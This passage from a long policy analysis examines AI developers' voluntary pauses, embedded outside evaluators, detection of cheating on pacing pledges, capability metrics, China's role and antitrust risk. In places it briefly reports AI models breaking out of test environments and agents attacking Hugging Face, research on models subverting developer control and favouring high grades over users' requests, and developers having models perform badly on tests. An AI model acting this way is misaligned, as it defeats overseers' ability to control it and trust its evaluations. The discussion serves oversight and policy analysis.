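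These pauses show that a developer can stop alone without being finished, contrary to the simplest version of the race belief. OpenAI stopped twice in six weeks without waiting for anyone and remained one of the leading developers. Altman and Brockman later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but the company could evidently bear it.

The pauses are weaker evidence about the kind of restraint campaigners want. The September pause lasted 11 days, about an eighth of a three-month lead. The developer in the earlier example lost so much by pausing because it stopped for good while its rival carried on. Nobody has tried a unilateral pause of six months. Siddiqui also reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. If it could use idle training chips to serve customers, it lost less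 by pausing than a company with chips to spare would have.

The incidents also gave OpenAI a selfish reason to stop, which it would not have had if everything had seemed to be working. A company whose models keep breaking out of their test environments risks lawsuits, criminal investigations and the loss of its customers, all of which fall on the company itself. A catastrophe that might happen in two years, and that any of several companies might cause, matters less to its finances. Anthropic's delay in November, which by Amodei's account followed no incident, is better evidence that a developer will slow down before something goes wrong.

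Altman and Brockman argued that their 11-day pause showed the need for shared rules, so that cautious companies would not fall behind. This is a fair argument for longer pauses, but it would be more persuasive with an estimate of how far the pause had set them back.

### A change of heart, a bid for power or a way to avoid laws?

Sacks suspected the companies of regulatory capture, which means shaping the rules to suit themselves. On the night of the September essay, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace frontier AI development without waiting for the government. "If you don't," he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or "an election-season psyop".

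The suspicion is reasonable, because licensed testers, embedded evaluators and safety documentation cost a company with $50 billion in revenue very little and might keep a smaller competitor out. Amodei's proposals cover only developers at or near the frontier, so they would spare small companies, but a challenger would become subject to the rules just as it was catching up.

By his own test, though, Sacks should have become less suspicious, because OpenAI paused its training eight days after the dare and Anthropic delayed its next model in November, both without a law requiring it. According to Axios, he still called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" too. Musk's support is also hard to explain as an attempt to protect a lead, because xAI was behind the other three. However, he expressed that support in three words on social media, which didn't commit him to anything.

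Other sceptics suspect the companies of wanting no binding rules. By early September Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause that would make the most advanced AI illegal, and members of the House were asking its speaker to keep them in session to deal with the threat. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. The accord fits this explanation well, because it gave Trump an alternative to legislation and committed the companies to less than their leaders had recently said was necessary.

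Amodei's November proposals would give the government the power to block his company's training runs, which a company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to request. He also wants any federal law to set minimum requirements that states can add to, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause. OpenAI's position is less clear, because the company has called for federal standards while working against mandatory audits in several states.

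The companies have also given something up to back some of their statements. Besides its pauses, OpenAI put off selling shares to the public. Altman said it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. The sacrifice was smaller than it sounds, since OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, according to Basu. On the day Brockman signed the accord, OpenAI also launched products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, the direction that had worried Jain about GPT-6.1 Astra.

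The motives probably differ between companies and between people in the same company. A sincere change of mind best explains the steps that required a sacrifice and improved no company's market position, such as Anthropic's training delay. The accord looks much more like a convenient way to delay legislation, at least for the signatories that have taken no visible action since.

### Three bills in Congress

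By early December, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. As Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.
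- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would make developers liable if their models did unintended harm to third parties, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

The developers' statements have probably helped these proposals a little. An executive who has asked for outside testers with the power to block a model cannot easily tell a Senate committee that the idea is unworkable. The SAFE AI Act's two most demanding features, evaluators inside companies and limits on pace, also appear in Amodei's plans. Its drafters could have taken them from him, from the employees who signed in July or from bank supervision, which already places officials inside banks.

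The accord may instead make regulation harder to pass. Opponents can point to its six signatures and argue that the companies are already policing themselves, which is how Trump and Sacks presented it. Its mention of future laws is too vague to help supporters of regulation much. If a bill reaches the president, who has called the accord morally binding, he can also say he has already dealt with the problem, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers.

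The November election will probably matter more than anything the companies signed. Republicans had done little to advance AI safety rules, but Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reports that Democratic leaders have joined the calls for a bill, and quotes an academic who said voters had shown they were "unhappy about AI".

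Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would not start until the middle of 2028, because they would take effect 18 months later. That is well after September 2027, the latest date in Amodei's warning about agents taking over the internet.

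## How can developers check that rivals are keeping their side?

Until a law puts inspectors inside AI companies, developers that promise one another restraint have to find their own evidence that the others are keeping the promise. A conditional commitment works only as well as that evidence lets each developer judge what its rivals are doing. In the earlier table of payoffs, a developer that pauses in the false belief that its rival has paused too gets 2 instead of the 20 it could have had by racing. If it wrongly believes its rival is still racing, it will race as well. The rival will eventually notice and resume, and each will then get 20 instead of 42.5.

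### What outsiders can see

| What a rival might want to know | What it can see from outside | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How capable the developer's models are | Released models, which anyone can test | Stronger models that the developer uses only internally |
| How much computing power it has | Data centres, their power supply and some chip purchases | Chips it rents from other companies, and what any of its chips are doing |
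| How fast its research is going | Papers, recruitment and improvements between releases | New training methods, and how much of the research AI is doing |

Data centres are the easiest of these to watch. A large one takes many months to build and can use as much electricity as a city, so it is hard to hide from satellites. But it looks much the same from outside whether its chips are training a forbidden model, running safety experiments or answering customers' questions. If a pause let companies keep selling their existing models, their data centres would stay busy. Rivals therefore had little evidence beyond OpenAI's word when the company stopped training its most capable models in September.

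Testing a rival's released models isn't enough, because the dangerous work may happen long before a release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors its models everywhere they run.

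METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which four competitors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each gave METR, an outside organization, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. The pilot covered a single month and examined the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. Checking a promise to slow down would take longer and would require records of what each company was training.

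### How quickly must someone notice?

Suppose the payoffs in the earlier table are monthly returns. Each developer gets 42.5 a month while both hold back. A developer that cheats gets 53 a month for *k* months, until its rival finds out. Both then race, and each gets 20 a month from then on. Each developer values later returns less, multiplying them by *d* for every month it has to wait.

Keeping the promise is worth 42.5/(1 − *d*) in total. Cheating is worth (53 − 33*d*ᵏ)/(1 − *d*), because the cheater's monthly return drops by 33 after *k* months. Keeping the promise is therefore worth at least as much as cheating when *d*ᵏ is at least 10.5/33, or about 0.318.

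The main reason to discount the future in a race is that the race may end. If *d* is the chance that the race will still be going next month, a developer who puts *d* at 0.9 expects about 10 months of racing, and one who puts it at 0.7 expects about three.

| Value of *d* | Expected length of the race | Longest delay before detection, in whole months | Chance of detection needed each month |
|---|---|---|---|
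| 0.9 | 10 months | 10 months | About 5% |
| 0.7 | 3.3 months | 3 months | About 20% |
| 0.5 | 2 months | 1 month | About 47% |

The last column is for a rival that has the same chance of noticing a violation each month, rather than being sure to notice by a fixed date. In either case, developers who expect the race to end soon need fast detection. This belief therefore makes restraint harder to enforce as well as harder to agree on.

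These deadlines may be too generous, because a developer that cheats can keep the lead it built in secret even after it is caught. If that lead were then worth an extra 10 a month, the rival would have to notice the cheating within seven months when *d* is 0.9, and within two months when *d* is 0.7.

Rivals will want evidence even from a developer that fears disaster too much to cheat, because they can't see how strong that fear is.

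Faster detection also brings more false alarms if investigators act on weaker evidence. If an honest developer had a 5% chance each month of appearing to cheat, and its rival always responded by racing, the agreement would have a 46% chance of collapsing within a year. Rivals therefore need a way to investigate a suspicion before they act on it, and the time an investigation takes counts towards *k*.

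### Six outsiders at Anthropic

In the September essay, Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step for *verifiability*" of any promise to slow down. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees whom Anthropic admitted in October received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools.

Independent evaluators can check safety information that a developer can't publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it can't make all its safety information public because some would help malicious users and some, such as details of its training, is commercially sensitive. An evaluator can read this material and publish only a conclusion, so rivals learn whether the company is behaving well without seeing how it builds its models.

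Anthropic can't veto METR's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require METR to remove sensitive information. METR may then tell readers that Anthropic did this and whether the report's findings depend significantly on the removed information.

Under these terms, METR assessed whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work began on August 12, two months before the announcement, and took 11 weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staffing at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

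### What METR found in November

METR concluded on November 5 that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A single score means little by itself, but Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, explains that a steeper trend indicates faster progress. Since October 2025, the trend for Anthropic's models had been 1.9 times as steep as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

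That figure depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

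According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details could help other developers move faster. This is a sensible precaution for a company in a race, but it seriously hinders verification, because the evidence that would best convince a rival may also help it catch up.

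METR also reviewed what Anthropic's August risk report said about automated research. It agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But the public and private versions of the report gave different impressions of how much AI was speeding up research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares them. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

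The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because a doubling of progress can trigger Anthropic's duties towards competitors. A rival reading the public report would have thought Anthropic was safely below the threshold. METR's access therefore produced information that a rival could use, including a criticism that Anthropic would presumably have preferred to keep unpublished. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. METR's review may have contributed to that announcement, although the company's earlier filing had supported the same conclusion.

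In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, mainly because of other evidence that had appeared since.

Gyges (2026) argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. But METR has contradicted Anthropic in public, which partly answers Gyges because a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do so.

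Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Anthropic could end METR's access, and might be most tempted to do so just after deciding to break a promise. Rivals would at least notice that METR had left, so a conditional commitment could treat the removal of an evaluator as a breach.

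### OpenAI's narrower pilot

OpenAI announced four outside assessors on November 16, each with a different task:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would be able to tell.
- METR will look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It also has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitoring again.
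- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI's researchers find and fix faults in training.

The terms of Transluce's pilot at OpenAI differ from METR's at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and they get six weeks with a handful of models, starting in early December. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's September promise.

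This access comes with limits on publication. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will see at least one such model, but only OpenAI and its foundation's safety committee will receive the findings. Those are the findings a rival checking on a pause would most need, because a company that cheated would do it with an unreleased model.

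Apollo's terms are somewhat better for outsiders. Six of its staff will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI's terms also include disclosure periods, which let the company ask assessors to delay publication.

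### Can a rival rely on an evaluator?

These arrangements would be too slow for developers who expect the race to end soon. METR published its findings about 12 weeks after arriving at Anthropic. If *d* were 0.7, 12 weeks would barely meet the three-month deadline for catching a cheat, and Apollo's four-month pilot would miss it unless Apollo reported problems along the way. An evaluator would need permanent access and permission to warn the other signatories immediately, without waiting for a full report and redactions.

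The evaluator would also need a precise claim to check. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific claims developers make about safety. The same method would suit a pause. For example, a developer might claim it had started no training run above an agreed size since a given date. An evaluator with access to the records of the developer's computing clusters could answer yes or no, which would reveal much less to competitors than the evidence Anthropic redacted.

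Someone still has to ensure that the evaluator sees every cluster the developer uses. A developer could open all the records it admits to having while doing forbidden work on chips rented through another company. An evaluator could look for such gaps by comparing the developer's records with outside evidence of its chip purchases, electricity use and payments for rented computing power. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could apply the same standard to each.

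### What would a limit measure?

If developers promise to slow down rather than stop, they need a way to measure their speed. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A model with a perplexity of eight is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

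Pachocki argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that other techniques mainly harness it. The common limits that OpenAI wants developers to adopt would therefore be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other measurements.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training. But he sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

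Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because it measures the raw model that comes out of pretraining, before reinforcement learning trains it to solve scientific problems or write code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that OpenAI's own scores differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

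Loss is also easy to game. A developer could train a model on text similar to the test or submit a weaker model for measurement. Scores are hard to compare even when no one cheats, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each need 1,000 bits to encode the same passage, so they predict it equally well. If one company divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the first model needs four bits per token and the second needs five, which gives them perplexities of 16 and 32. Measuring bits per character would remove this discrepancy, and an evaluator could keep the test passages secret, but differences in training data would still affect the scores.

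Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which the limit doesn't cover. That could make models more dangerous. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) cites Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, which showed that models can increasingly favour what they think will earn a high grade over what users asked for as reinforcement learning progresses.

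Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress would continue under a limit. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best such models did overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models follow the same pattern, which Ivanov considers far from certain, freezing perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because developers would move staff and chips to the methods that were still allowed.

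Kaplan nonetheless published Anthropic's loss curve "in kind" 12 days after OpenAI released its own, and offered to collaborate on shared measures. OpenAI had not waited for anyone else to disclose first. The exchange is a small example of the reciprocity that conditional commitments depend on, though neither company had to slow down.

### Other yardsticks

| Limit on | What an evaluator would have to inspect | How a developer might get round it |
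|---|---|---|
| Scores on a benchmark index | The strongest internal model | Making the model perform badly on the tests |
| Computing power used for research | Records of what every cluster is running | Finding more efficient methods, or labelling research as customer service |
| How soon a new model may help build the next one | Records of how staff and other AI systems use each model | Arguing that the new model isn't much better than the old one |

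A benchmark index covers all of training, including reinforcement learning. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling in the length of the tasks models could complete, so a limit of five points a year would have let task length double annually. But METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from almost no acceleration to nearly three times the old rate, depending on the analysis. Companies would have to agree on the exact calculation before anyone exceeded the limit, because afterwards each would favour whichever method showed it had stayed within the limit.

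Amodei proposes blocking models whose safety hasn't kept up with their capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid disputes over which models to block. Computing power is easier to measure than risk, and it leaves physical evidence such as chips and electricity bills.

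A fixed cap becomes less effective over time because researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. In Anthropic's illustration of a normal year, algorithms become three times as efficient. At that rate, a cap would have to fall by two-thirds every year to keep effective computing power constant, and by more if AI sped up the research. Perplexity reflects these gains when they improve pretraining, so the two limits could complement each other.

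A waiting period is harder to check from outside, but it may slow progress more than a delay that everyone can see. Lifland's group modelled the steps in Amodei's November essay and estimated that a 60-to-90-day wait on every model improvement would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would postpone it by about two weeks if kept throughout. The six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its other research would continue. These are median results with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the last one is slightly too low. But a rival that checked only when Anthropic started its next training run could easily miss a breach of the waiting period, which matters more.

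## Who has to join, and may competitors lawfully agree?

Even a limit that everyone can measure restrains only the developers that accept it. If nobody has to slow down until every developer has joined, no outsider can overtake the group, but each developer has a veto. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all agree is 66% with four developers and 35% with ten. A developer that knows the others need its signature can also hold out for concessions. A smaller group is easier to assemble but leaves outsiders free to catch up.

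### How much time can a lead buy?

Amodei argued in his September essay that democracies in a group that excludes China can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If they slow by more, he wrote in a passage that Berkowitz quotes, Chinese projects "will pull ahead, creating significant national security risk".

Suppose a group of developers is three months ahead of an outsider, meaning the outsider needs three months at full speed to reach the group's present position. If the group drops to half speed, it makes half a month's normal progress each month while the outsider makes a full month's. The lead therefore shrinks by half a month each month and is gone in six months. The group makes three months' normal progress in that time, so it gains three extra months for safety work.

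The group would have gained the same three months at any other reduced speed. If it moves at a fraction *s* of full speed, a lead of *L* months lasts *L*/(1 − *s*) months, which is always *L* months longer than the same work would take at full speed. The group can gain more only if the outsider slows down too.

| Group's speed | Outsider's speed | How long the lead lasts | Extra time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
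| Stopped | Full | 3 months | 3 months |
| Half | Full | 6 months | 3 months |
| 90% | Full | 30 months | 3 months |
| Half | Three-quarters | 12 months | 6 months |
| Half | Half | Indefinitely | No limit |

The minimum group therefore depends on how much time its members want to gain, because it must include every developer who is behind the leader by less than that time. Gaining a year, for example, requires every developer less than a year behind. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two of safety research, and a three-month lead would provide a quarter of the shorter period.

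The rule may be too strict, because it assumes that an outsider keeps racing after it catches up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a follower that has caught up holds back because it also fears disaster. But a government that values the lead for military reasons is unlikely to count on that. A group could protect itself by agreeing to return to full speed once an outsider is only a month behind. With a three-month lead, the group could run at half speed for four months and gain two months.

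### How far behind are the outsiders?

AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. He used scores from Artificial Analysis, which tests models on many benchmarks. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. At half speed, a seven-month lead would last 14 months.

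Both estimates compare only released models. The leading American developers have stronger models that they have not released, so their real lead may be longer, though Chinese developers may also be holding models back. Benchmarks can also make a trailing developer look closer than it is, because it can train its models to do well on well-known tests.

Some of the outsiders are American. Amazon, for example, did not sign the White House accord, and by Raschka's measure its Ergo, the best downloadable American model, was about six months behind. A group of the accord's signatories therefore could not gain much more than six months without Amazon, even if every Chinese developer joined.

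Export controls can lengthen a lead by slowing the follower. Chinese developers have used Nvidia chips in data centres abroad without importing them. Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to this computing power entirely. If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would progress at half its previous speed, and an American group that also slowed to half speed would keep its lead. However, this is Moonshot's own forecast, and the company has an interest in making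 the controls look harmful. It might also find ways to use its remaining chips better.

### Would China take part?

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but neither meeting appears to have dealt with the speed of development. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

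Amodei has ranked possible agreements with authoritarian governments by difficulty, according to ABC News. He thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, is the most feasible. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing to a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side with a deterrent. The arrangement Bessent described would be among the easiest to agree on, because it restricts one use of AI and leaves both countries free to develop it as fast as they can.

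Chinese developers have promised little that would help. Those that signed the Seoul commitments had published no safety frameworks by late 2025, and none appears to have offered to slow down if American companies do.

*Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, is sceptical of Anthropic's June offer of a joint pause. It points out that Anthropic published the offer three days after filing confidentially to sell shares, and released a powerful new model five days after making it. It calls Anthropic's willingness to take part "vague" and suggests that a pause would preserve the company's advantage by raising barriers to newcomers. It also objects that some American companies now work on classified military networks, which makes their research even harder to check, and that AI could pass through several generations while governments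 were still negotiating.

Americans made many of these criticisms first, and the analysis cites several of them. It dates from June, before Anthropic delayed its own training, and that delay partly answers the charge that the company wanted only others to stop. The analysis is also one university's commentary, not the Chinese government's position.

A Chinese developer has a further reason for suspicion. If everyone moves at half speed, a company three months behind stays three months behind. Anthropic also wants the United States to stay ahead. Its *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI, and that their main task is to avoid squandering a substantial lead in computing power. A request for joint restraint from the same company could easily look to Beijing like a request to stay in second place. China would probably want something in return. Access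 to chips is an obvious candidate, but it would shorten the lead that is supposed to protect the United States if talks fail.

### When is a slowdown a cartel?

An agreement among American developers alone would be easier to negotiate, but it might be illegal. Competition law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to give customers less, and a pact to improve products more slowly can look like such an agreement.

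Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust (competition) law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, usually including agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, which means they won't consider any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could put a coordinated pause in this category, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

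The rule of reason might not protect a pause either. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers can't rely on that. Customers can sue for three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government approves the pause.

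This legal risk could make a conditional commitment unattractive again. In the earlier example, a developer lost 5 from bad publicity by refusing to sign and almost nothing by signing. If its lawyers put the expected cost of lawsuits at more than 5, it would refuse.

European law is at least as direct. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty on competition explicitly prohibits agreements that limit "technical development." In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An AI pause would have a far better purpose, but the case shows that the Commission will punish a pact to hold back technology even if nobody fixes prices. The treaty exempts agreements that promote technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, as long as they restrict competition no more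 than necessary. Developers would have to persuade the Commission that avoiding a catastrophe counts. That might not be easy, since the EU's antitrust chief argued in September 2026 that competition in AI reduces risk (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

### Which kinds of cooperation are safer?

The legal risk depends heavily on the design. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under this scheme, a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models until they have adequate safeguards. The table compares the scheme's four versions with ordinary safety cooperation.

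| Arrangement | Risk under American law | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low | There is no agreement |
| Developers share safety standards and test methods | Usually moderate or low | Courts would probably weigh the benefits |
| Each developer hires the same auditor, whose findings trigger pauses | Uncertain | One company's failed test holds back another company's product |
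| Developers sign a contract to pause | High | A court may see an agreement to limit output |
| A law requires the pause | None | Obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

Felstead points out that commitments, duties to notify rivals, verification and penalties all make a pause more likely to last, but also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. Even OpenAI's charter promise to assist a rival could create legal problems, because the rival would presumably have to agree to accept the assistance.

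Sharing information carries some risk if it helps companies coordinate prices or launch dates. An outside evaluator that reports only whether rivals are complying can reduce that risk. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models, but only on publicly released ones. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that fear of regulators may explain the restriction. But antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over exemptions suggests.

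Government action would be safest. If Congress required frontier developers to wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next, they could all wait without agreeing with one another to do so. American law also generally lets competitors lobby together for legislation, so the companies can jointly ask for a limit that they might not lawfully set by contract. The White House accord created no legal duties, so it doesn't offer the same protection, but its four layers should be fairly safe because they don't restrict output.

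### Who wants an exemption?

In September, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He wanted a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman's refusal to wait for a waiver is consistent with Amodei's position, because a company can improve its own safeguards without anyone's permission, while a joint limit on the rate of progress is legally risky.

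The Trump administration reacted coldly. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said in a personal opinion that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies request new regulations and an exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In October, Law360 reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, and that the administration called this "moat-digging," meaning protecting a business from challengers (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

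Congress had looked more receptive. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that earlier in the year senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, but no such exemption appears to have become law by early December.

Felstead proposes building on two existing laws. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research by requiring courts to judge it under the rule of reason, which means weighing its effects on competition rather than condemning it automatically. The Act can also limit damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Congress could extend it, for a limited time and subject to review, to restrictions that demonstrably reduce a specific danger. The other law, passed in 2015, lets companies share information about cyber threats without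 breaking antitrust law. That approach would suit warnings about dangerous models but wouldn't cover a pause.

The agencies could also act without Congress by issuing new guidelines. In December 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Ferguson voted against the withdrawal, so he may be more open to new guidelines than to an exemption. Most of the antitrust experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred guidance to an exemption. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) goes further and calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

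This suspicion is healthy, but guidelines alone may not be enough for a real slowdown. They describe how the federal agencies will act, but customers can still sue. An exemption limited to a published agreement with an end date and an outside auditor would be much harder to abuse than general permission to talk about safety. It would protect the companies only in the United States, so they would still have to satisfy the European Commission.

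### Can each company promise separately?

Campaigners may hope to avoid the problem by asking each company for its own public promise. If a company decides on its own to slow down, there is no agreement that could be prosecuted, and American courts do not treat companies as conspirators merely for imitating one another.

But promises that refer to each other can start to resemble a contract. On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly and that this harmed paying subscribers (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' public replies as acceptance. The complaint cites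 no leaked emails or secret meetings.

The plaintiffs also cite the executives' remarks about antitrust, arguing that Amodei's call for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating and that Altman's refusal to wait for one shows intent. The day after Altman's remark, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. His confirmation may help the plaintiffs more than the essay does, because it suggests direct contact between rivals. But the September statements set no rate of progress, so the companies can argue that there was nothing definite to agree to.

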